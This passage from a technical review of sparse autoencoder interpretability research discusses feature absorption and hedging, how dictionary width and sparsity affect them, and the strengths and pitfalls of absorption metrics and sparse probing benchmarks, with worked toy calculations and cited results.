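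Artificial data avoids this difficulty because researchers choose the features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features and trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents. When they strengthened the correlations between features, most SAEs reconstructed the activations better but their latents became worse at detecting the features, as hedging predicts. The effect was small, and results were mixed on how well the latents' directions matched the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that overlap between feature directions and the hierarchy among features mattered more.

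### Could a middle width be best?

Chanin and colleagues conclude that making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption produces more hedging. Absorption requires the child feature to have its own latent, while hedging requires it to lack one. In the example of city names, an SAE too narrow for a Paris latent tends to mix Paris into its city latent. In an SAE wide enough for both latents, the city latent may stop firing on Paris.

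Hedging shrinks with width and absorption grows, so their combined harm could be smallest at an intermediate width. This would happen only if each increase in width removed more harm from hedging than it added from absorption up to that point, and less beyond it. If absorption did little damage, the widest SAE would still be best. The balance would also differ between concepts, since common features tend to get their own latents before rare ones. At a single width, the city latent could fail to fire on Paris (absorption) and still contain part of the feature for a small town that has no latent of its own (hedging).

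No published study appears to have measured a best width resulting from this trade-off. Chanin and colleagues kept the width at 32,768 and varied how heavily a Matryoshka SAE weights the reconstructions from its smaller nested dictionaries, which are prone to hedging. An intermediate weighting beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on three benchmark measures, including sparse probing. This suggests that the two errors can be balanced against each other, but not that any particular width balances them.

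The post describes one quantity, the decoder's offset, that did reverse as width grew. In toy models the offset picks up part of every missing feature, so the team expected it to shrink as hedging declined. It shrank until the SAE had roughly 2,000 to 4,000 latents, then grew as width increased to 131,000 latents. The team doubts that the growth reflects hedging and suspects that many small, unrelated changes to the offset were accumulating. In Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents, the offset generally shrank with width.

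Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, found a middle optimum that does involve width, using a different criterion. They looked for the SAE that needs the fewest bits to describe an input at a given accuracy. If each active latent's value takes B bits, the total is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

A narrow SAE needs more active latents to reach the same accuracy, which raises L0, while a wide one needs more bits to specify which latents are active. When Ayonrinde and colleagues tested SAEs on images of handwritten digits, one of intermediate width and L0 gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes. Narrower SAEs learned small fragments, and wider ones learned nearly whole digits. But width and L0 changed together, and they did not measure hedging or absorption.

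Researchers could test this more directly on artificial data with known features by measuring both errors in the same latents at many widths. So far, *SynthSAEBench* and the tests with known features in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* have used SAEs of only one width, 4,096.

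## Feature absorption in wide dictionaries

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified feature absorption and found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. If a general latent for cities stops firing on Paris, someone who reads only the texts on which it fires will not notice, because those texts mention cities and the errors are in texts where it fails to fire. Width matters because each latent that a wider dictionary devotes to a specific case can stop a more general latent from firing on that case.

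### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a spelling task, where the right answer is known for every word. Gemma-2-2B is good at naming a word's first letter when its prompt includes a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word's token. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space that represents a property such as "starts with S".

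They then found the latent that best matches each probe. In a Gemma Scope SAE from layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent tracks words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81. F1 combines precision P and recall R into a single number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Precision here is the share of the latent's firings that fall on S words, and recall is the share of S words on which it fires. (In the earlier example of "don't stop", the description made the predictions, so the two terms were the other way round.)

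The S latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens fires instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the S latent normally does, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

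To check that the model uses this information, Chanin and colleagues ablated each active latent in turn and measured how far the model's score for the answer "S" fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by even 0.5. To test whether the effect came from something else about the word, such as its meaning, they removed only the part of the latent's direction that lies along the S probe and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect, so it had been supplying the first letter of "short".

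### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a toy model by changing only how features co-occur. They generated activations from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on these activations. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. They then made one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one, as a child feature does with its parent. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent added both directions to the reconstruction.

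Absorption reduces the average number of active latents per input. Without it, the parent's latent fires on 25% of inputs and the child's on 5%, for an average of 0.30. With absorption, the parent's latent fires only on the 20% of inputs where the parent occurs alone, and the child's still fires on 5%, for an average of 0.25. Both arrangements reconstruct every input perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favors absorption.

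Chanin and colleagues prove this with a family of SAEs that runs from no absorption (δ = 0) to full absorption (δ = 1). With f₁ as the parent's direction and f₂ as the child's, the weights are

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

When only the parent is present, its latent has the value 1 and the child's has the value 0. When both are present, the parent's latent has the value 1 − δ and the child's has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

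$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exact for every δ. If p₁ is the share of inputs with the parent alone and p₁₂ the share with both, the average sum of the latent values is

$$p_1 + (2-\delta)\,p_{12}$$

The sum falls steadily as δ rises, from 0.30 to 0.25 in the example. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent, which many SAEs do not allow. If the direction were fixed at length one, the child's latent would need a value of √2 under full absorption, and the sum would be 0.271, still less than 0.30. Since the proof compares only the SAEs in this family, it establishes that the penalty pushes towards absorption, but not that every SAE ends up with absorption.

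A wider dictionary can give more child features their own latents. Suppose the parent feature is still present on 25% of inputs and has several children, each present on 2% of inputs, with no two on the same input. Suppose also that the parent's latent does not fire when a child with its own latent is present.

| Children with a latent | Active latents per input, no absorption | Active latents per input, full absorption | Parent latent's precision | Parent latent's recall |
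|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.52 |

With six such children, the parent's latent fails to fire in almost half of the cases it seems to represent, but it has no false positives. A narrower SAE with no latents for these children would avoid this loss of recall but risk hedging.

In real SAEs, the parent's latent does not always stop firing completely when the child is present. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption and found it when they let the parent's strength vary around 1. At a strength of 1, the parent's latent had a value of 0.22 when the child was present, compared with 1 when it was absent. At a strength of 0.75, it did not fire if the child was present. The child's latent adds a fixed mixture of the two directions, and the parent's latent adds a small correction when that mixture contains too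 little of the parent. A weaker form of this absorption appeared when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time.

Absorption can also benefit TopK SAEs because, like composition, it frees one of the k active latents. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features with an average of two active latents per input.

A general latent can fail to fire on some inputs that contain its feature even when the features have no hierarchy. In the post *Broken Latents*, an SAE had eight latents for four features that occurred independently, each on 20% of inputs. Two of the four spare latents died, and one duplicated an existing latent. The fourth learned the combination of two features and fired in place of their individual latents when both occurred. This is the composition described earlier, and it requires more latents than features.

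The same post reports tests of tied SAEs, which use the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. Absorption requires these weights to differ, because the parent's encoder has to subtract the child while its decoder does not. A tied SAE with spare latents learned each feature exactly, even when some were children of others, but one with fewer latents than features mixed parents and children. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed what looked like absorption, perhaps because they too had fewer latents than the model has features.

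### Telling absorption from splitting

A letter's latent can also split without losing any cases. One Gemma Scope SAE from layer 0 has one latent for words that start with a lowercase l and another for those that start with a capital L. Together they cover the letter, and a researcher can easily find both. In absorption, the missing words are scattered among many specific latents, and a researcher can't guess which words are missing by looking at the letter's latent.

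To avoid counting useful splits as absorption, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on the k latents that best predict a letter, increasing k by one each time. If an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they add it to the letter's main latents. In the SAE with two latents for L, adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later latent raised it by less than 0.01. A latent for a single word such as "short" fires on too few of the letter's words to reach the 0.03 threshold.

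They then count a token as absorbed if it meets all of these conditions:

- The linear probe on the model's activations classifies the first letter correctly.
- None of the letter's main latents fires.
- Ablation finds one latent whose effect on the spelling answer exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
- That latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out tokens on which a main latent fires weakly and tokens on which absorption is spread across several latents. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the word's own activation has little effect.

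For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. They find the main latents in the same way, using the same threshold of 0.03. Then they measure how much each active latent contributes along the probe's direction, which is its value multiplied by the component of its decoder direction that lies along the probe. If M is the total from the main latents and A is the total from the absorbing latents, the score for a token is

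$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A+M}$$

If the S latent fires weakly on a word and contributes 2 units while other latents contribute 6, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Under the original measure, this word would not count as absorption because the S latent still fires. A token scores zero if the main latents account for the full strength of the letter in the model's activation. The final figure is the average score over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

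SAEBench has settings that could restrict which latents count as absorbing, but the published values leave them off. Any latent outside the main set counts if it contributes positively along the letter probe's direction. The score therefore includes absorption spread over many latents, but it can also include latents that overlap slightly with that direction for unrelated reasons.

Both measures depend on the 0.03 threshold to separate splitting from absorption. If a very wide SAE divided a letter among a hundred latents, each covering 1% of its words, few of them would raise F1 enough to join the main set. Both measures could then report absorption even if the hundred latents together covered every word. This is just as bad for someone who wants one latent per letter, but it is a different fault from a general latent with hidden exceptions.

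### How absorption changes with width and L0

Chanin and colleagues applied their measure to the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, in layers 0 to 17. Absorption rates were higher in the wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on another letter's, which worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

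L0 also affected the letter latents in these SAEs, which tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though no SAE's latents matched the linear probe. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as the best settings, because the ideal L0 differed between letters. The latents for rare letters such as z did best at the lowest L0.

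In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give figures that separate the effects of width and L0. They tested 18 TopK and 18 ReLU SAEs of three widths on the first-letter task with a Gemma model. They count a token as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, none of the letter's main latents fires, and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the letter's strength in the activation. The precision and F1 in this table are for the latent that best matches each probe, averaged over the 26 letters.

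| SAE | L0 | Precision | F1 | Tokens absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4k latents | 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 4% |
| TopK, 65k latents | 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 41% |
| TopK, 65k latents | 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 3% |
| TopK, 65k latents | 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0% |
| ReLU, 65k latents | 187 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 12% |

At an L0 of 40, the wider TopK SAE had more precise letter latents but ten times as much absorption and a much lower F1. A letter with these average scores would have a recall of about 0.82 in the narrower SAE and 0.26 in the wider one. The toy arithmetic predicts this drop in recall without a drop in precision. The wider SAE also had many more specific latents. For a typical letter, 579 of its latents had at least half of their firings on tokens that the narrower SAE's letter latents covered.

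Raising L0 to 160 almost eliminated absorption in the wider SAE, but precision fell to 0.42, and F1 was still below the narrower SAE's. At an L0 of 640, the latent chosen for a letter fired, on average, on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. A higher L0 therefore reduces absorption by making the latents fire more broadly. None of the three 65k TopK SAEs in the table had letter latents as good as those of the 4k SAE.

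The effect of width on absorption also depends on L0. When Zhang and colleagues gave each letter equal weight, the 65k TopK SAEs absorbed 22% to 32% of tokens at an L0 of 20 to 40. (The table's 41% is higher because that figure gives common letters more weight.) At an L0 of 160 or more, TopK SAEs of every width absorbed at most 2.4%, so width could make little difference.

The main latents in these TopK SAEs seem to fail to fire because other latents outcompete them for the k active places. Zhang and colleagues examined tokens on which only a more specific latent fired. With k = 20, the encoder still gave the letter latent a positive score on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The encoder had therefore detected the letter, but other latents scored higher. The letter latent usually missed the top k by a wide margin, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900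 when k was 80 or more. Widening the dictionary at a fixed k adds competing latents without adding active places, which may be why absorption grows so much at low L0.

In the toy proof, by contrast, the parent's encoder subtracts the child's direction, so under full absorption the two encoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.71. Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder directions of parents and children in real SAEs are almost perpendicular. This doesn't rule out subtraction, because a latent that equally subtracted the directions of a hundred perpendicular children would have a similarity of only about −0.1 with each.

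In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption in seven SAE architectures. Averaged over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, absorption worsened from 4k to 65k latents in all seven, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It also worsened with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k to 1M latents, which they tested at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A higher L0 generally reduced absorption.

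The two studies disagree about ReLU SAEs. SAEBench found more absorption in them than in any other architecture at 65k, while Zhang and colleagues found an average of at most 7.8% across letters in any ReLU SAE. The difference in measures probably explains much of this disagreement. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, Zhang and colleagues found that the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, but no other single latent took over on the rest, so their measure does not count those tokens as absorbed. SAEBench adds up small contributions from many latents, so it can give the same tokens a high score. The ReLU SAEs represent letters poorly by either measure, but absorption may not be the reason.

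### What first letters can miss

Most of these results come from one task with 26 concepts. A letter is an unusual parent because it has hundreds or thousands of words as children, many of them common enough to have their own latents in a wide dictionary. A concept with only a few children would probably lose less recall. The labels also come from spelling, so they may differ from the property that the model represents.

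Zhang and colleagues found such a difference when they looked, for each letter in each SAE, for the most selective latent that covered most of the letter's tokens. That latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. In 55%, it covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens often had the letter in second place. The latent for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". These latents seem to represent something like "this letter is near the start", so their low precision for first letters need not be a flaw in the SAE.

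Low recall can have causes other than absorption. The b latent missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and the m latent missed ones that begin with "meN-", but no other latent had absorbed the first-letter feature for these words. The model represents their first letters weakly, and the linear probe often fails on them too. The absorption measures count only words that the probe classifies correctly, so they exclude many such cases, whereas a plain recall score counts all of them as SAE failures.

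Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured absorption in another kind of hierarchy, families of related concepts. They propose an SAE whose units each cover a small subspace instead of a single direction, so one unit can represent months in general and also distinguish individual months. In GPT-2, with matched budgets, this design had less absorption in these families than ordinary SAEs, but its reconstructions were less accurate. The lower absorption fits the view that absorption comes partly from making a family and its members compete for separate latents.

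Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained SAEs on three models' representations of images. Without a labelled hierarchy, they inferred one from which latents tended to fire together. For example, one SAE had a general (parent) latent for birds and more specific (child) latents for chickens and eggs. In ordinary TopK SAEs, the parent often fired more weakly than the child, and its strength did not consistently rise and fall with the child's. The researchers call this soft absorption. It occurred even in pairs selected because the parent usually fired with the child. Matryoshka SAEs had fewer cases in which the parent did not fire, but they remained prone to soft absorption. Measures that only record whether a latent fires would miss it. The study did not vary width systematically, so it is unknown whether soft absorption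 grows in wider dictionaries.

### A threshold for merging a family

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for when absorption should occur, but uses the word in a different sense. In its model, the SAE replaces its separate latents for apple, banana and pear with one latent for fruit, whereas in the first-letter task the specific latents survive and the general one fails to fire on some inputs it should cover.

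The model gives each child the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the direction shared by the family and rᵢ is the part specific to that child. All of these directions have length one and are perpendicular, and α sets the size of the specific part. Suppose k children are present on an input, and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents reconstruct the input exactly at a cost of λk. A single family latent costs λ but misses the k specific parts, which adds an error of α²k. The family latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

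$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.50 with two children present and 0.33 with four. With only one child present there is no threshold, because a latent for that child incurs the same sparsity penalty as a family latent and makes no error. In the first-letter task only one child is ever present, since a token cannot be both "short" and "snake". The formula therefore cannot explain why the S latent fails to activate on "short". Dictionary width is also absent from the formula, because a latent is penalized only when it is active.

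On artificial data, the point at which the family latent became more efficient was within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings. This check compared efficiency directly, without training an SAE. When *HiPACE* trained TopK SAEs, the change came within one step of the predicted number of active latents in 12 of 16 settings. The other four all had families of 16 children, and there the SAEs kept a family latent alongside latents for the specific parts.

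The evidence from a real language model is less direct. The team tested SAEs for Pythia-160M on word families from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Their preregistered test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted threshold and how often a family's members shared the same strongest latent. The correlation was +0.41, so the test failed, which the team attributes mostly to differences in family size.

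They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a word family as a whole with how closely they match its individual members. On families not used to develop the measure, and after controlling for family size, the correlations were in the predicted direction, at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. These correlations did not appear in randomly assembled families. The results suggest that the structure of a word family affects how an SAE represents it, but they do not show whether a wider dictionary would merge fewer families, which was not tested.

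## Sparse probing for known concepts

First letters are only one kind of concept. Sparse probing extends the test to others, such as whether a review is positive, what language a text is in or which profession a biography describes. Researchers take labelled texts, run them through the model and record the latents' values. They pick the latent that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones, fit a classifier that uses only that latent, and usually score it on texts that played no part in the choice. For a latent with value z, the classifier is

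$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(wz + b)$$

where σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1, and training sets w and b. A classifier can also use several latents, each with its own weight. Write m for how many it uses. (Most papers call this number k, the same letter as the number of active latents in a TopK SAE.)

When the classifier can use only one latent (m = 1), a high score requires a single latent that tracks the concept by itself. If the classifier could use every latent, a high score would show only that the SAE had kept the information somewhere.

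### How researchers pick and score latents

Gao and colleagues tried every latent. Their 61 tasks include sentiment, occupations, news topics and languages. For each task they fitted a separate classifier to each latent and recorded the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big]$$

Here y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The loss is 0 for a classifier that is always certain and right, and about 0.69 for one that always gives a probability of 50%. The score is the lowest of many losses, so a wider SAE also has more chances to get a low score by luck, unless the final score is computed on fresh texts.

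In this formula, z_i is the latent's value before TopK sets most latents to zero. A latent that detects the concept but is not among the top k therefore still counts, so this test would fail to detect much of the absorption that Zhang and colleagues found in TopK SAEs.

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues used 35 tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. They cut each text to 128 tokens and averaged each latent's value across them. Then they ranked the latents by the difference between their average values on positive and negative examples, and fitted classifiers to the top one, two and five latents. Each task had 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

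Ranking by mean difference is much faster than fitting a classifier to every latent, but it is biased towards latents that fire strongly. Suppose one latent fires with a value of 2 on 20% of the positive examples, another fires with a value of 1 on 30% of them, and neither fires on negative examples. The mean differences are 0.4 and 0.3, so the first latent ranks higher. But on data with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first latent gives 60% classification accuracy and the second gives 65%. Karvonen and colleagues chose the method because earlier work found that it did about as well as more complicated methods.

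In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the largest collection of tasks, with 113 datasets. The concepts range from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They also ranked latents by mean difference, but used only the values at the last token of each text. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

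SAEBench later added a version of this test called sae-probes. It uses all 113 datasets and sets the strength of the classifier's L1 penalty by cross-validation, testing several strengths on held-out parts of the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that sae-probes was the most reliable of the quality measures it audited and could detect differences as small as 0.004 between single-latent scores, compared with 0.035 for the original version.

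Averaging over tokens may also hide some splitting. For example, a wide SAE might have separate latents for French articles, French verbs and so on instead of a single latent for French. Each fires on only some French words, but nearly every French text of 128 tokens contains all these kinds of words, so any one of the latents can identify the language after averaging. If the probe used only the last token, the split would lower the score because only the latent for that token's kind of word would fire.

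### Missing concepts and split concepts

Extra latents can raise a probing score by adding a missing concept or lower it by splitting an existing one, as the weekday example showed. To see how much splitting can lower the score, suppose a narrow SAE has one latent for computer code, while a wider one has separate latents for Python, C, HTML and Java. Half the test texts are ordinary prose and half are code, divided equally among the four languages. Each latent fires on every text of its kind and on no others.

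The narrow SAE's code latent classifies everything correctly. In the wider SAE, the best single latent recognises a quarter of the code and makes no mistakes on the prose, so its accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 1 = 62.5\%$$

All four latents together reach 100%. More generally, if a concept splits evenly into s latents and the classifier uses m of them, with m no larger than s, the accuracy is

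$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{2s}$$

The AUC gives the same numbers. A single latent ranks a quarter of the code texts above all the prose, and the other three quarters tie with the prose. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

Absorption usually lowers probing scores less than a complete split does. If the wider SAE kept a general code latent that missed 20% of the code, that latent would still score 90%. Absorption can therefore increase a lot while probing scores barely change.

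Probing accuracy depends on the labels as much as on the latents. The wider SAE does better when the task is to distinguish Python from the other three languages, because the narrow SAE's code latent fires on every example. This table gives the accuracy on both tasks, assuming half the examples are positive and no other latents help.

| Task | Narrow SAE, m = 1 | Wide SAE, m = 1 | Narrow SAE, m = 4 | Wide SAE, m = 4 |
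|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or prose | 100% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Python or another language | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

A benchmark with many tasks averages over such cases. With m = 1, the narrow SAE has the higher average if more than four sevenths of the tasks (57%) are like the first row, and the wide SAE does if the share is smaller. Near 57%, the two averages are almost equal, even though the scores differ by at least 37.5 points on every task. With m = 4, the wide SAE's average is never lower. Greater width can therefore appear to help or hurt with the same two dictionaries, depending on m and on how broad the labelled concepts are.

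If the narrow SAE had no code latent, it would score 50% on both tasks, and the wider SAE would score higher with either value of m. This case is probably more common among very narrow dictionaries, which have room for few concepts.

In practice, a labelled concept may not match a single feature even in the model itself. To imitate this, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes artificial tasks whose labels combine several known features, such as "feature A or feature B". Its example is "is the letter L", which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. An SAE that learned both features perfectly would still do badly on the combined label with m = 1.

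### Scores at different widths

Gao and colleagues report the clearest benefit of width. On GPT-2 small, probe loss generally fell as they added latents, except at the very high k described earlier. On GPT-4, the probe scores of SAEs with 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents improved throughout training, although the labels were not used in training. In the largest SAE, latents for the tested concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training. A wide SAE that stops training early might therefore do badly on this test even if it would eventually have learned the concepts.

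Leask and colleagues found no general benefit from greater width in the eight GPT-2 SAEs from their stitching experiments. They tested each SAE on eight datasets, once with the best latent and once with the best 50. They describe the relation between width and single-latent accuracy as "complex and dataset dependent". So although reconstruction error fell steadily across these SAEs, the best latent for a given concept did not reliably improve. The variation between datasets is what we would expect from the example of code and Python, but it could also be noise.

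Gao and colleagues used the same layer of the same model, so the difference doesn't come from the model. They used TopK SAEs instead of ReLU ones, trained them to convergence, and averaged over many more tasks. They also counted latents that detected a concept but fell outside the top k. Any of these differences could make width look more useful.

In SAEBench, single-latent scores differed little between widths of 4k, 16k and 65k, or between architectures and sparsity levels. For Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k to 1M latents, the only probing trend Karvonen and colleagues report is higher scores in later layers. All their SAEs beat a baseline that uses the most useful single number in the raw activation instead of a latent. This baseline scores 0.65 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

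Kantamneni and colleagues tested width more directly in Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and called it "relatively unimportant". Narrower SAEs did slightly better on average, but the slope was almost zero. Higher L0 and larger m both improved the scores. Karvonen and colleagues also found that L0 could matter, since their best single-latent scores came from 65k ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. A comparison between widths could therefore mislead if the wider SAEs were also sparser.

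The nearly flat slope averages over all 113 datasets and all values of m. If concepts split in wide SAEs, those SAEs would do worse with one latent and better with a hundred, and the two effects could cancel in the average. Width could still substantially affect the best single latent, which is what matters to someone who wants one latent per concept.

The most recent results extend to 524,000 latents. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, measured probing scores on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs largely stopped improving as width grew from 16,000, but their own design, BeFOND, kept improving up to 524,000. At that width, BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with their 8 billion.

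BeFOND has no encoder and instead adjusts its latents' values over several steps. An ordinary encoder computes every value in a single step, so when two latents have overlapping directions, each responds partly to the other's feature. In BeFOND, once one latent has accounted for part of the activation, the evidence for overlapping latents falls. BeFOND's training rule also helps it learn rare features faster. Vafaii and colleagues show on artificial data that the step-by-step adjustment matters more as features overlap more. Their result suggests that the plateau in ordinary SAEs comes at least partly from how these SAEs detect and learn features, and that extra latents can help when those methods improve.

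### One latent or several

Adding latents to the classifier helps on real data too, but by very different amounts. For one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports these average accuracies:

| Test | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAEBench probing | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| sae-probes | 0.763 | 0.800 |

Going from one latent to five adds 13 points on the original test but fewer than 4 on sae-probes, so the gain from using more latents depends heavily on the tasks and the details of the test.

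A gain from more latents doesn't have to come from splitting, because several latents that are each only loosely related to a concept can identify it better together than any one of them alone. Kantamneni and colleagues plotted the AUC on each dataset for values of m from 1 to 512. Scores rose on almost all datasets, in most cases fairly smoothly, though some jumped at a particular value of m. A smooth rise would be expected if many latents each contributed a little, while a jump suggests that an important latent has just joined the classifier.

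The choice of m can also affect which SAE scores best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they used. On the original SAEBench test, the rankings with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs, chance would produce a correlation this low more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that changing m reverses the ranking. It does show that the two settings can't be assumed to agree.

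### Comparison with ordinary probes

Even a classifier that uses several latents rarely matches one that uses the model's activation directly. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from SAEs with 16k, 131k or 1M latents.

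With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve results overall when training examples were scarce, one class was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. Logistic regression usually did better than SAE probes when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

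SAE probes can look better when compared with a weak baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat the ordinary last-token methods on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But these SAE probes used the whole text, while the ordinary probes used only the last token. When they added an ordinary probe that could also use every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

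These results show that the selected latents miss some of the information about the concepts that the model's activations contain. They are weaker evidence of whether the latents match the model's features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over an ordinary probe, which can fit any direction to the labels.

### When a high score misleads

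A latent can score well without representing the labelled concept. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task is to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single latent reached an AUC of 0.82, but it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. On three news-topic tasks, one latent scored about 0.99 because it tracked text length. A wider dictionary has more latents that might match such quirks, so some of its gains on such tests could be accidental.

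Some of the labels in the SAEBench tasks clearly depend on little more than which words a text contains. Karvonen and colleagues found that a probe with access to the full activation reached 94% accuracy on Pythia-1B, and still reached 84% on a copy of the model with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. When the probe used only a few latents, SAEs trained on the random copy did much worse than SAEs trained on the real model, so sparse probing does detect something the model learned in training.

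Labeling errors can lower a good latent's score. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that seems to fire on ungrammatical sentences. Its AUC on a standard grammar dataset was only 0.76. When they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with the dataset's label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the majority more often than an ordinary probe did.

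A narrow dataset can also hide gaps in what a latent detects. In a 131k-latent SAE, one latent detects the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase. They did not check whether a narrower SAE has a latent that covers both languages. If one does, the loss from splitting the concept by language would show up only in a multilingual dataset.

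## Precision, recall and sensitivity of explained latents

Sparse probing tests only latents that match a labelled concept. For the rest, researchers read texts on which a latent fires, describe what those texts have in common and check the description against more text. A good description fits the texts on which the latent fires (recall) and no others (precision). Sensitivity measures the latent itself, by how often it fires on new texts that resemble its known examples.

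The earlier example of a "don't stop" latent described as "stop" comes from Gao and colleagues. That description gets a high score under the original version of automated interpretability scoring, which depended mostly on recall. They warn that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because the latents become more specific and a description that is much too broad still covers nearly all of a specific latent's firings.

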